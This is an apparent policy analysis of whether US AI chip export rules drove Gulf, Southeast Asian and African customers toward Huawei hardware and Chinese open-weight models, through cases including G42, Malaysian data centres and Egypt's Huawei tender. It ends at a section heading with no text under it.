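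The timing of G42's decision supports the view that product quality mattered most. G42 broke with its Chinese suppliers in late 2023, soon after the terms became stricter and long before BIS relaxed them. It told Bloomberg that it wanted to work with the most sophisticated AI companies, which were American. The UAE had bought Chinese armed drones when Washington refused to sell it American ones, so it was not opposed in principle to Chinese technology. In 2025, Huawei was offering the Gulf only a few thousand of an older chip, so a buyer hoping for 35,000 GB300s had no real alternative.

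The best evidence for the bargaining view is how much US officials wanted Huawei out. According to Lim, Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called Microsoft's deal with G42 "a positive development" because it pushed Huawei out. G42's Chinese equipment therefore gave it more to offer in negotiations than a company without any would have had. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) describes the November 2025 authorisations as part of a broader policy of "Compute Diplomacy". The threat of turning to Huawei did not have to be realistic at the time, because Washington might well have worried about what Huawei could supply in 2028.

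But the largest US concessions came after the buyers had given up their Chinese option. G42 agreed to remove its Huawei hardware 19 months before it received authorisation for 35,000 chips, and Amin publicly ruled out Huawei while he was still waiting for his own authorisation. Buyers who want to use Huawei as a threat do not usually promise never to buy from it. The promises could still be broken, and Washington may have approved the chips partly to make sure the buyers kept them.

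The UAE had more to offer than distance from China. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*, the UAE's ambassador, Al Otaiba (2025), mentioned the authorisation alongside Emirati investment in American data centres, energy and chip manufacturing. In July 2026, BIS justified the licence exemption by citing the UAE's help in the war with Iran and its investments of over $1 trillion in the United States. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* described the exemption simply as a reward for that help. Senator Elizabeth Warren suspected an improper motive, pointing out that the royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump cryptocurrency company.

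BIS did not give Saudi Arabia the July exemption, even though Huawei and Alibaba were well established there. If having Chinese alternatives won countries better terms from the US, Saudi Arabia should have done at least as well as the UAE. The war is a more convincing explanation for the difference, though two countries are too few to be sure.

If Washington did soften its terms to keep customers, the lack of switching since then is weak evidence of how customers would have responded to strict terms. Critics of the Diffusion Rule can reasonably argue that nobody left because BIS withdrew the rule in time. That argument cannot explain G42's decision in 2023, because G42 made it while the terms were still strict. The decision is therefore the strongest Gulf evidence against the substitution argument, although a company controlled by a national security adviser probably cares more about relations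 with Washington than a bank or a retailer would.

Records of the negotiations would help separate the two explanations. If Emirati or Saudi officials showed American officials an offer from Huawei, and the Americans then raised the number of chips or dropped a condition, the threat of buying from Huawei worked. If the security conditions of November 2025 are no lighter than those Microsoft and G42 accepted in 2024, buyers probably won little by bargaining over them.

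Huawei's growing exports may provide another test. If quality matters more, buyers should start rejecting US conditions as Ascend chips get closer to Nvidia's. If bargaining matters more, they should keep buying from Nvidia but on easier terms.

G42's April 2027 deadline could provide evidence sooner. Members of Congress were pressing for tighter chip controls in November 2026, after the abrupt departure of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Hancock reports concern in the Gulf that Washington might become more reluctant to approve exports. If BIS demands tougher conditions and G42 accepts them without approaching Huawei, G42 probably still has no better alternative. If G42 opens talks with Huawei and BIS then backs down, the bargaining explanation will look much stronger.

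## Southeast Asia: the response to the November 2026 rule

On 19 May 2025, six days after BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that her country would be the first to run Huawei's Ascend chips "at national scale", with 3,000 of them by 2026 and a model from DeepSeek. The announcement seemed to give the rule's critics their first example of a country turning to Chinese suppliers. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that "the full Chinese stack is here" and that Washington was getting rid of the rule "just in time", according to Taipei Times (2025).

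A day later, Teo's office retracted her remarks about Huawei without giving a reason. Huawei said it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia. The trade ministry then denied that the government had developed, supported or managed the project, according to CRN Asia's *Skyvast's US$160 million AI infrastructure project draws govt clarification*.

### One server in Malaysia

The project belonged to Skyvast, a private Malaysian company. It planned to spend $160 million, including $60 million on the 3,000 chips, with Huawei and a Chinese chip-testing company as partners. Developing Telecoms reported that it had one server with eight Ascend chips at the launch. Even if those were 910Cs, the best Ascends then available, they matched only about six of Nvidia's H100s. Skyvast's deadline for all 3,000 is the end of 2026, and no public report appears to show that it has installed more than the first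 eight.

Skyvast signed its agreement with Huawei in April 2025, when Malaysian buyers still expected the Diffusion Rule's caps. The rule could have influenced the agreement, but its caps would hardly have constrained a project of this size. Skyvast could have ordered about 1,700 H100s a year under the rule without a licence, and the project's 3,000 910Cs would match about 2,400 H100s.

US pressure probably did more to discourage the project than to cause it. The week before the launch, BIS warned companies about using Ascend chips. In its statement, Malaysia's trade ministry promised to comply with export control laws. It was hard to announce a Huawei system in Malaysia even though the US was about to loosen its terms.

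### A rule, a scandal and a blacklist in one month

By November 2026, Malaysia had much more to lose. In the first nine months of the year, it approved RM123.5 billion (about $29 billion) of investment in data centres and cloud computing, 35.2% of all approved investment, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). In all of 2021, it approved RM1.25 billion. Approval does not mean the money has been spent, and only 55 of the country's 117 approved data-centre projects were operating in November. Approvals had also slowed before the rule. The first half of the year accounted for RM95.8 billion, which leaves less than RM28 billion for the third quarter.

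The 2026 remote-access rule is close to a natural experiment, in which a policy changes conditions for one group but not for a similar one. The Philippines, whose operators generally don't need the new licence, is probably a closer match for Malaysia than Kenya is, so comparing Malaysian and Philippine contracts over the next year or two should be a fairer test of the critics' argument.

The first weeks are harder to interpret because much else happened at the same time. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and a large Nvidia customer, of passing Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies this.

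| November 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | The press reports an affair between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive |
| 12 | Nvidia's chief executive resigns |
| 13 | Bankers say about half of financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres have stalled |
| 16 | BIS announces the remote-access rule |
| 19 | The rule takes effect |
| 24 | BIS adds Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List |
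| 30 | Huawei Cloud opens its Ascend 950 service to overseas customers |

President Trump also announced a plan that month to restrict American companies from building data centres abroad.

The bankers' estimate predates the rule. It appeared in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026), published three days before BIS announced anything. The bankers, who spoke anonymously, were reacting to the Megaspeed scandal and to controls they expected. They thought the delays could last up to six months, until Washington made its intentions clear. Their estimate counted deals rather than their value.

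Even so, this is probably the best evidence that uncertainty alone can stop a project. Brad Smith warned in 2025 that customers would lose confidence in American supply, and lenders in Malaysia did. But they responded by waiting, and Teoh does not report that any of them suggested financing Huawei equipment instead. One investment banker said that once the United States starts investigating a company, "no lender will touch you". A bank that cautious would be unlikely to finance Huawei's Ascend chips, since BIS's guidance on them also covers financing.

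### Four governments

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centres to comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He said the rule would give investors "clear direction", but he planned to ask Washington how the licensing would work. Tan's *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that, after BIS listed Megaspeed and its affiliates, Malaysia's investment authority prepared to advise every data centre not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them services. Refusing them space seems to go further than the listing required.

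Singapore said it was studying the rule and talking to affected companies. It was also "exploring how to facilitate trusted access for Singapore companies" (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*), which suggests it hopes to negotiate easier terms. Thailand's vice-minister for commerce said her country was prepared and would look more closely at data centres, and Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies about its effects (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). There is little else on the public record about Thailand's or Indonesia's response.

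None of the four governments appears to have publicly threatened to buy from Huawei. They had good reason not to, since the rule allows Washington to punish countries that tolerate evasion. The United States was also Malaysia's largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, at about RM60 billion, compared with RM38 billion from China. A government could still raise the possibility of buying from Huawei in private, as Gulf officials may have done.

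The rule affects three groups in the region differently: Chinese companies that rent Nvidia chips there, the operators that house those chips, and local customers. The critics worried mainly about local customers, but most of the news since November has been about the Chinese companies and the operators.

### Chinese companies that rent Nvidia chips

Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) reports that Chinese cloud companies and data-centre operators were expanding across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia in August 2026. It is unclear how much of the region's capacity they use, partly because Malaysia does not require data centres to disclose their customers. Industry estimates cited by Teoh suggest that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market.

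In *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026), the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero uses known owners and tenants to estimate that 32% of working capacity in the four countries has links to China. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the share would be 63%. For Malaysia and Thailand, her estimate is over 45%.

These figures overstate how much capacity the rule will affect, since they cover data centres in general. Some of the capacity runs social networks and online shops for Chinese companies, and the rule exempts their recommender systems. Other tenants will rent too little to reach the threshold.

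The loss could still be serious for China's AI companies. Garcia Herrero cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that China rents 23% of its computing power abroad. About two thirds of that comes from Southeast Asia, so the region supplies roughly 15% of China's total computing power.

ByteDance, for example, arranged to use 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a cloud operator in Malaysia. Nvidia said at the time that the deal was legal, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. By Nvidia's published figures, those chips match about 82,000 H100s, more than a hundred times the threshold in the new rule. ByteDance can't avoid the licence requirement by moving to another country, because it applies to Chinese use worldwide. Garcia Herrero notes that deals in Japan are already under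 review.

To replace that one cluster with Huawei chips, ByteDance would need about 162,000 Ascend 950DTs to match its total processing performance (TPP), or 72,000 to match its memory bandwidth. The larger number is half of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Garcia Herrero doubts that Chinese chips can fill the gap immediately.

The rule will probably push ByteDance and Alibaba towards Huawei's chips, but mainly in China. In March both were already planning to order them, according to Capacity's *Huawei AI chip gains orders from ByteDance and Alibaba* (2026). They have little reason to bring Huawei's scarce Ascend chips to Malaysia for training, because they could run them at home. Much of the appeal of renting in Johor was access to Nvidia chips they could not import into China.

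Chinese companies might bring some Ascend chips to Southeast Asia to serve users there, particularly where they have already paid for space and power. If Ascends do appear in Johor, it will matter who is using them. A data hall that ByteDance had filled with Ascends would be evidence that controls on Chinese companies had changed what those companies buy, but not that a Malaysian customer had abandoned an American supplier.

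The rule may also weaken Alibaba as a competitor in Malaysia. One of the newly listed companies, Speedmatrix, operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data centre, according to a New York Times report cited by Tan. But Alibaba may have used those chips for its own models rather than for customers.

### The operators that house the chips

Most data centre operators in Southeast Asia provide colocation, which means they supply the building, power and cooling, and tenants bring their own machines. Garcia Herrero puts the share at 84% of the region's data centres. These operators do not usually choose between Nvidia and Huawei, so they can only move to Huawei's Ascend chips if they find tenants that want to install them.

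Landlords also rely mainly on bank loans, which they still have to repay if a Chinese tenant leaves. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, told Mustaffa that projects depending heavily on Chinese customers could have trouble raising money. A former manager of a Malaysian project predicted that up to half of the capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen".

Some of that capacity might never have been built anyway. The same manager said operators had contracted for more electricity than their customers needed, to lock in the price, and had reserved half of it for Chinese clients they expected later. The industry already faced doubts about its financing and returns, according to The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026).

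For many of these operators, the most likely immediate effect is therefore a delayed or cancelled building. The better-placed ones will look for American tenants, as Barath Harithas expected restricted operators to do under the Diffusion Rule. OpenAI had already agreed to rent computing from two Malaysian sites run by Firmus, a data-centre company that also operates in Australia, Singapore and Indonesia, according to Pulse 2.0's *Firmus Surpasses 900 MW Contracted Capacity With OpenAI Partnership And Malaysia Expansion*. Even with OpenAI as its customer, Firmus will need a licence to import the chips if it buys them itself and has no American parent.

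Operators that own accelerators and rent them out have a more direct reason to consider Huawei. One is YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate and Nvidia partner. YTL's power company, which owns the group's data centres, lost an eighth of its market value in the week of the Megaspeed revelations, as investors tried to gauge how much business it did with Megaspeed. Nvidia lets its cloud partners do up to 49% of their business with Chinese customers, so a partner near that limit could lose almost half its revenue.

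But YTL still needs licences for its next Nvidia chips, so buying Huawei's Ascend chips would be a large risk. Operators with American owners have even more reason to avoid Huawei, and US private equity firms own four of the region's ten largest operators. The most plausible hosts for Ascends are operators that already depend on ByteDance and are unlikely to find American tenants.

No operator in the region appears to have announced a move to Ascend since the rule, and analysts do not seem to be predicting one soon. The boldest forecast, from 2025, is mainly in the headline of Kaohoon International's *Huawei to Dominate AI Chip Markets in SEA and Middle East*. The article reports only Huawei's offers that year, which had not led to any sales.

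Operators' silence over sixteen days is weak evidence, because they would take longer than that to choose a new supplier. They also have good reasons to wait. BIS is taking comments until 19 January, and members of Congress want to add further controls to the annual defence bill, according to *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026). Garcia Herrero thinks much depends on talks between the United States and China before their trade truce ends on 10 January. An operator that bought Ascend chips now might find in February that it could have bought Nvidia chips. Serene Nah, who runs the American data-centre company Digital Realty in Asia, pointed out that the rule was still interim.

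### Local customers

The rule requires almost no paperwork from banks or ministries that only rent computing, but it could affect the supply available to them. At first it may make Nvidia computing cheaper. Operators that don't get a licence by 17 February will have to drop their large Chinese customers or rent them less computing, but they will still own the chips. Running an accelerator costs much less than buying one, so an operator will usually prefer to rent it out at a discount than leave it idle. A local start-up could then pay less to rent Nvidia chips that ByteDance had been using, which would make Huawei's offer less attractive.

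The benefit may be small where the Chinese tenant owns the machines, because the operator would get back only an empty data hall. It would also shrink as the chips aged, because local operators need licences to replace them. Customers would then be more likely to move to the exempt American clouds than to Chinese ones.

Some customers will choose Huawei regardless of the rule. Huawei Cloud has had data centres in Indonesia since 2022, planned to add a fourth availability zone there in 2026, and has more than 300 local partners, according to *Huawei Cloud Deepens Reach in Indonesia*, a company press release published by AAP. In Thailand, Huawei has launched an AI initiative with telecoms companies, model developers and universities. These relationships could make it easier to sell the Ascend 950 service, but Huawei's Indonesian cloud business began four years before the rule, so its existing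 customers there are not evidence that the rule drives customers to Chinese suppliers.

Customers that want their own hardware, such as a Malaysian university that would rather not rent from Microsoft, have the strongest reason to switch. How many of them buy Ascend chips will depend largely on how quickly BIS processes licence applications.

Trump's plan to keep American data centres at home could also undermine the advantage the rule gives American clouds. Kenanga Research, a Malaysian firm, estimates that about 36% of American hyperscalers' overseas capacity could move to the United States, which would affect about 10% of Malaysia's data centre pipeline (Xinhua, *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring*, 2026). Those figures imply that American hyperscalers account for a little over a quarter of the pipeline. Kenanga thinks a complete withdrawal is unlikely,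 because many customers need data centres nearby and the United States is short of power.

The plan's details are not yet final. If Washington restricted building by American companies in Malaysia and also refused licences to local operators, Malaysian customers could run short of nearby American computing. That shortage would give them a much stronger reason to consider Huawei than the paperwork does now, if Huawei had chips to sell.

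## Africa: the Egyptian tender and the shortage of nearby data centres

Customers in Malaysia may run short of nearby American computing if Washington restricts new building there, but most of Africa is already short of nearby computing. The continent has nearly 18% of the world's people but only 0.6% of its data-centre capacity, according to World Bank figures cited in *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy sign $1bn deal for Egypt AI data centre* (Williams, 2026). An industry association counts 360 megawatts in operation, about a quarter of Malaysia's total, and estimates that only about 5% of Africa's data centres are ready for AI. If a shortage of nearby data centres is enough to send customers to Huawei, Huawei should be winning in Africa.

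### Huawei's bid in Cairo

In August 2026, Bloomberg reported that Huawei had bid on an Egyptian government tender for AI data centres. Huawei offered 1,408 Ascend 950 chips for training models and another 600 chips, either 950s or older 910Bs, for two clusters to run trained models. It proposed to build everything in 12 months. A completed sale would be the first confirmed export of Ascend chips, according to *Huawei bid to build Egypt’s AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling* (Stan, 2026).

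The order was small. If all 2,008 chips were 950DTs, they would have about the same total processing performance (TPP) as 1,000 of Nvidia's H100s or 270 of its GB300s, which fit in four racks. They would also be less than 1% of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so Huawei could probably deliver them despite its shortage.

Huawei's hardware may not have been cheap. At the September price in China, 2,008 chips would cost about $75 million. Nvidia chips would cost about $11 million to match their TPP, or about $40 million to match their memory bandwidth. Huawei may have offered Egypt a large discount, but its bid price is not public.

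The bid included surveillance software as well as chips. Huawei and its partner iFlytek, a Chinese company that makes surveillance technology, offered software that recognises vehicles and people using a national population database and shows a whole city on one screen. The data centres would serve the military, the security services and other parts of the state. One slide in the companies' 102-page presentation included the badge of China's Ministry of Public Security. These details come from Al-Eqtisadiah's *"هواوي" تعرض على مصر بناء مراكز ذكاء اصطناعي.. وواشنطن تتحرك*, an Arabic version of the Bloomberg report. A government that mainly wanted the surveillance system might have chosen Huawei even if Nvidia's chips were cheaper and easy to import.

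When US officials learned of the bid, the State Department approached Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft about a rival offer. Until then, American AI companies had not seen Egypt as a target market, and the Trump administration had not made it a priority. It is unclear whether officials repeated in Cairo their warning that using Ascend chips could break US law.

### The Nvidia data centre

Xi Jinping arrived in Cairo on 1 September for his first visit in ten years, and he and President Sisi agreed to "expand cooperation" on AI. After Xi left, Egypt's communications minister met a group of American data-centre developers, according to Lee. On 9 September the minister announced Egypt's first large AI data centre, a $1 billion project with Nvidia technology and a planned capacity of 200 megawatts. Nieuws.nl's *Egypte zet stap naar eerste AI-datacenter met Nvidia* (2026) was one of several reports that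 mentioned the announcement and Huawei's bid together, and readers could easily conclude that Egypt had turned Huawei down.

But the two are almost certainly different projects. The Nvidia data centre belongs to a commercial venture between Vodafone Business, the Egyptian engineering company Elsewedy Electric, and Cassava Technologies, a pan-African company and Nvidia's cloud partner on the continent. Cassava will run the data centre and rent out accelerators, Vodafone will bring in customers, and Elsewedy will handle construction and power. Huawei was bidding to build dedicated systems for the Egyptian state. The customers may overlap, since Cassava's *Launch of Egypt’s First National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Factory* lists government entities among the expected beneficiaries. However, an army would not normally run its surveillance on a commercial cloud.

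Preparations for the venture also seem to have begun before Huawei's bid became public. Cassava named Egypt in March 2025 as a future site for Nvidia chips, and the three companies signed their agreements only 13 days after Bloomberg's report. They are unlikely to have negotiated a project of this size in that time, though Egypt may have timed the announcement with Washington in mind.

The headline figures describe the finished project. It will start with 20 megawatts over three years, and Egypt expects $200 million of foreign investment at first and $1 billion on completion, according to Tanner's *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy Electric form Africa Data Centers Egypt*. Even 20 megawatts would support about 10,000 Nvidia chips at the density TrendForce estimates for Stargate UAE, with more than 30 times the computing power of Huawei's bid.

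Neither Egypt nor Huawei appears to have announced the result of the tender, and there is no public record of a formal American bid. Egypt has kept working with American companies. *Egypt and NVIDIA Prepare AI Cooperation MoU Covering Compute, Skills and Startups* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that by late September Egypt's communications ministry was preparing a memorandum with Nvidia on computing, skills and start-ups. In November, the American company Aedan Looking Glass and a Saudi-backed developer announced a $750 million AI data centre in Egypt's new capital, according to *US firms partner on $750mn AI data centre in Egypt’s New Capital* (XOL Africa, 2026). These projects would not prevent Egypt from buying Huawei's system for its security services.

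### Did US terms bring Huawei in?

Egypt is one of the few African countries whose buyers have needed a US licence for advanced chips since 2023, so if US terms affect purchases anywhere in Africa, they should do so there. But there is no public evidence that Egypt had tried to buy American chips for these data centres and been refused or faced a long delay. Huawei had worked in Egypt for decades and was responding to a government tender, so it would very likely have bid whatever the US rules were.

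The AI Diffusion Rule would have made a small order of American chips easier than it was in August 2026, when an Egyptian ministry needed a licence. Huawei's 2,008 chips have a combined TPP of about 16 million, which is within the rule's exception for small orders. The ministry could therefore have bought equivalent Nvidia chips with only a certificate, as long as BIS did not object to how it would use them.

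That requirement could put off American sellers more than Egyptian buyers. A licence application takes time and legal advice, which are easier to justify for a billion-dollar sale to G42 than for $11 million of chips in a country where the seller has little other AI business. This is probably the most plausible way for a compliance burden to help Huawei in Africa, and it resembles the experience of small satellite suppliers that stopped exporting under ITAR. But no American company is known to have stayed out of the Egyptian tender for this reason.

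Restrictions on use may matter more. Washington can attach conditions to a licence, and it might well forbid the mass surveillance that Huawei and iFlytek were offering to support. Egypt would then more closely resemble the Gulf states that bought Chinese armed drones, which came with fewer conditions. The US would have lost a customer because of its strict terms, but some US officials might be content with that.

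Issa Adeli's *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race* (2026) suggests another difficulty. Washington now negotiates access to chips country by country, and Egypt does not yet have a deal comparable to the UAE's, which is the clearest model. The UAE obtained its terms after promising enormous investments in the United States, which Egypt cannot afford. Individual bargains may therefore be harder on poorer countries than a fixed rule, even if they involve less paperwork. Adeli also thinks Huawei would build faster and probably more cheaply than an American supplier, but gives no prices.

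The Egyptian case is better evidence that a Chinese offer attracts American attention. US officials had shown little interest in Egypt's AI plans, but they began looking for American bidders once they heard about Huawei's offer. Other governments may have noticed, and if they now invite Huawei to bid mainly to get a better American offer, the number of Huawei bids will overstate how many customers want its chips.

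### Cloud regions and telephone networks

All three African cloud regions in the October 2023 count were in South Africa. Google opened one in Johannesburg in January 2024, and Huawei opened one in Cairo that May. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had no cloud regions in Egypt at the time. An Egyptian bank that wanted a large foreign cloud company to store its data in the country therefore had an obvious reason to choose Huawei, regardless of its view of US export rules.

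South African customers have had both American and Chinese clouds in their own country since about 2020. Elsewhere in Africa, most customers who want a large foreign cloud still have to send their data abroad. Local operators and telephone companies fill some of the gap. In June 2026, for example, two months before the reports of Huawei's bid, Egypt licensed a $400 million data-centre and cloud project by the local company Hassan Allam (O'Grady, *Egypt approves major data centre project*).

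Huawei's telecoms contracts are a bigger advantage in Africa than in most places, since by one widely quoted estimate it built about 70% of the continent's 4G networks. It is also courting African governments, including those of Egypt and Kenya, on education and health care. A person familiar with Huawei's approach told Bloomberg that it largely follows Beijing's diplomatic relations with each country. If so, Huawei is not choosing markets because American chips are hard to get there. It is courting Kenya even though Kenya generally needs no US licence for them.

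Yet telephone companies may buy AI chips from a different supplier than the one that built their networks. Vodacom, the South African company that controls Vodafone Egypt, has long been a Huawei customer, but the Egyptian venture chose Nvidia. Vodafone Egypt will own about 30% of the venture. *Vodacom eyes SA and Kenya for AI data centre hubs after Egypt* (McLeod, 2026) reports that Vodacom also sees South Africa and Kenya as future AI hubs.

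### Chinese loans and two national data centres

In April 2019, Kenya signed an agreement with Huawei for a national data centre and smart-city systems at Konza, a planned technology city south of Nairobi. China financed the project, worth about $173 million, with a loan on easy terms. In June 2021, Senegal's president, Macky Sall, ordered his government to move all its data from foreign servers to a new national data centre near Dakar. The centre cost about €70 million. China lent the money, and Huawei supplied the equipment and technical support.

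US restrictions on AI chips cannot explain either decision, because BIS first imposed them in October 2022, after both had been made. The data centres were also ordinary ones, meant for government records and services. Sall wanted the data kept in Senegal, and a Chinese loan let him build the data centre without raising all the money first. An American cloud company would usually have offered to rent Senegal computing capacity located in another country.

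The two projects may still affect later purchases of AI. A ministry whose records are already in a data centre full of Huawei equipment will find it easier to add Huawei's AI service than to bring in another supplier. That choice could then look like a response to US rules, even though the government made the important decision in 2019 or 2021.

China may not be able to repeat these deals on the same scale. By 2023, its lending to African governments had fallen more than 80% from its 2016 peak. The United States also finances African data centres. Its development lender committed up to $300 million to Cassava's data-centre business in 2020. The financial explanation therefore fits Cassava's decision to build on Nvidia chips as well as it fits Senegal's decision to buy from Huawei.

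### Delays without licences

In May 2024, Microsoft and G42 announced a $1 billion geothermal-powered data centre in Kenya. The Biden administration presented the project as a model of its AI diplomacy in Africa, but Al-Eqtisadiah now describes it as stalled. Chip licences are unlikely to be the reason.

Cassava's first Nvidia project was late too. The company promised capacity in South Africa by June 2025 but only began installing it in March 2026. South African buyers, like Kenyan ones, do not generally need licences. When Cassava announced the project, BIS was still planning to enforce the Diffusion Rule, so Cassava chose Nvidia despite the prospect of caps. It did not switch to Huawei during the delay.

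| Decision | US licence needed for advanced chips? | Supplier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, Konza data centre, 2019 | No such rule yet | Huawei, with a Chinese loan | Built |
| Senegal, national data centre, 2021 | No such rule yet | Huawei, with a Chinese loan | Built |
| Kenya, geothermal data centre, 2024 | No | Microsoft and G42 | Stalled |
| South Africa, Cassava, 2025 | No | Nvidia | Nine months late |
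| Egypt, Vodafone and Cassava venture, 2026 | Yes | Nvidia | Agreed, no reported construction by 7 November |
| Egypt, government tender, 2026 | Yes | Huawei bid | No announced winner |

Huawei's two clear successes came before any AI chip controls existed, while the largest Nvidia project on the list is in a country where buyers need a licence. If US terms were driving African customers to Chinese suppliers, we would expect roughly the opposite. Six decisions are far too few to measure the effect, and they are some of the best-known cases rather than a representative sample. But finance and local capacity are enough to explain most of them.

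Electricity may be a bigger obstacle than licences. Egypt has had power shortages for years, and Williams considers electricity supply the main risk to the new data centre. If Egypt cannot power 20 megawatts of Nvidia chips, buying Ascend chips instead would not help, because they need more electricity for the same work.

CNN argued in *The US wants the world to pick a side on AI* (2026) that many countries may find China's offer more compelling. An African finance ministry could easily prefer a package with a loan, a short construction schedule and engineers who already work in the country. Even if Washington offered easier licences, the ministry might still choose that package.

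The Egyptian venture will be a better test of US terms, because it will need a licence for its Nvidia chips. If BIS delays the licence for a year and the venture's customers sign with Huawei Cloud in Cairo, the critics will have a convincing African example. If BIS grants the licence promptly and Egypt still buys Huawei's system for its security services, the surveillance software or the financing will be a more likely reason than US rules.

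## Chinese open-weight models: a switch that needs no Chinese cloud

An Egyptian ministry might wait months for Nvidia chips or a Huawei cluster, but it can download Alibaba's Qwen in an afternoon. Supply is not limited, because copying a model costs almost nothing. A 32-billion-parameter version is about 64 gigabytes and fits on a single Nvidia H100, which the ministry can rent from the American cloud company that already holds its data. It can also rent the several accelerators needed for larger models, such as Kimi K3 from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI.

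Open-weight models therefore easily meet two of the substitution argument's premises: the Chinese supplier can always deliver, and customers can switch easily. If strict US terms push customers towards Chinese suppliers anywhere in the AI stack, the effect should appear first in models.

Washington and Beijing also can't take back a downloaded model by imposing restrictions later, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The chips remain under US rules, though, so a Malaysian operator that runs Qwen on its own Nvidia accelerators needs the same licence to import them as one that runs an American model.

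### Downloads, users and new models

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which covers about 1,500 models, finds that Chinese open models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and have since widened their lead. Most of the available figures come from Hugging Face, an American website where developers share models. *China is winning the open source AI race* (daily.dev) gives the site's downloads from February 2025 to February 2026, and *China wins the open model race* (The Decoder) gives a narrower count of popular new models. Two articles in the state-run Global Times relay more recent figures. *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026) gives downloads by developer, and *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026) reports a South Korean study of what local developers build on.

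| Measure | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of downloads, year to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% |
| Share of downloads of popular new models, 2025 | 44.2% | 27.9% |
| Downloads in six months to August 2026 | Qwen: over 3 billion | Google: 418 million; Meta: 227 million |
| Base of 1,845 new South Korean models, January to August 2026 | 49.3% | 35.9% |

Three billion downloads in six months is more than 16 million a day, too many for each to be a person choosing a model. Much of the traffic probably comes from software, since a server may download the same file every time it starts. Models with fewer than 1 billion parameters, which make poor chatbots, account for 83% of all downloads to date, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). Download counts can also miss real use, such as when a bank keeps running one saved copy of Qwen or uses it through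 Amazon.

The South Korean figures are closer to a count of decisions, because someone had to choose each base model. But a student's experiment counts as much in them as a product with a million users.

OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, is a better guide to actual use. In the second week of June 2026, its four most-used models all came from Chinese companies, according to *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026). But OpenRouter's data exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI or run a model on their own machines, and its users may be unusually sensitive to price.

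None of these measures shows how much use comes from the Gulf, Southeast Asia or Africa. But Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates DeepSeek's market share in the second half of 2025 at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, with low shares in Europe and North America. Microsoft also estimates that Africans use DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions.

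Microsoft bases its estimates on data that its products send back, adjusted for differences in devices, internet access and population. The adjustment matters a lot in African countries, where most people go online by phone. The estimates seem to cover people who use DeepSeek's chatbot rather than companies that run its model elsewhere. The chatbot's users send their questions to a Chinese company, so they are closer to being customers of a Chinese cloud than the ministry is with its downloaded copy of Qwen.

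### State-backed projects that started from Qwen

Each of the three regions has at least one model based on Qwen. AI Singapore, a government programme, builds the SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages. It based early versions on Google's and Meta's models, and in November 2025 it added one based on Qwen. In Abu Dhabi, a state-funded university and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model based on Qwen, in September 2025. In Uganda, the non-profit Sunbird AI worked with the government on Sunflower, a Qwen-based model for more than 30 Ugandan languages.

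Other projects chose American models. The first versions of Indonesia's Sahabat-AI started from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, and its developers are now working with the government on a platform for citizen services, according to Fulcrum's *Advancing Southeast Asia’s AI Future Through Sovereign AI Models*. A full list would be hard to compile because a ministry does not have to disclose which model its chatbot uses.

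### Customers that American companies turn away

Gordon notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in China or Hong Kong. Since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused to serve companies anywhere in the world that are more than half owned by entities from countries it does not serve. A Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance therefore cannot buy Claude, even if it is willing to complete compliance paperwork.

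Refusals like these probably do send users to Chinese models. DeepSeek has some of its highest shares in Belarus, Cuba and Russia, which Microsoft describes as places where American services face restrictions or where access to foreign technology is limited. This is the clearest evidence for the substitution argument at any layer of the stack, but it concerns outright refusal, mostly in countries under heavy sanctions.

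Most customers in the Gulf, Southeast Asia and Africa can buy American models, so lack of access does not explain DeepSeek's popularity in Africa. Microsoft says that the chatbot is free and does not require a credit card, and that Huawei and other Chinese companies promoted it through partnerships and telecoms services. In many places DeepSeek was also the default chatbot on phones from Huawei and other Chinese makers, according to ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek’s AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026).

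### Nineteen days without Fable 5

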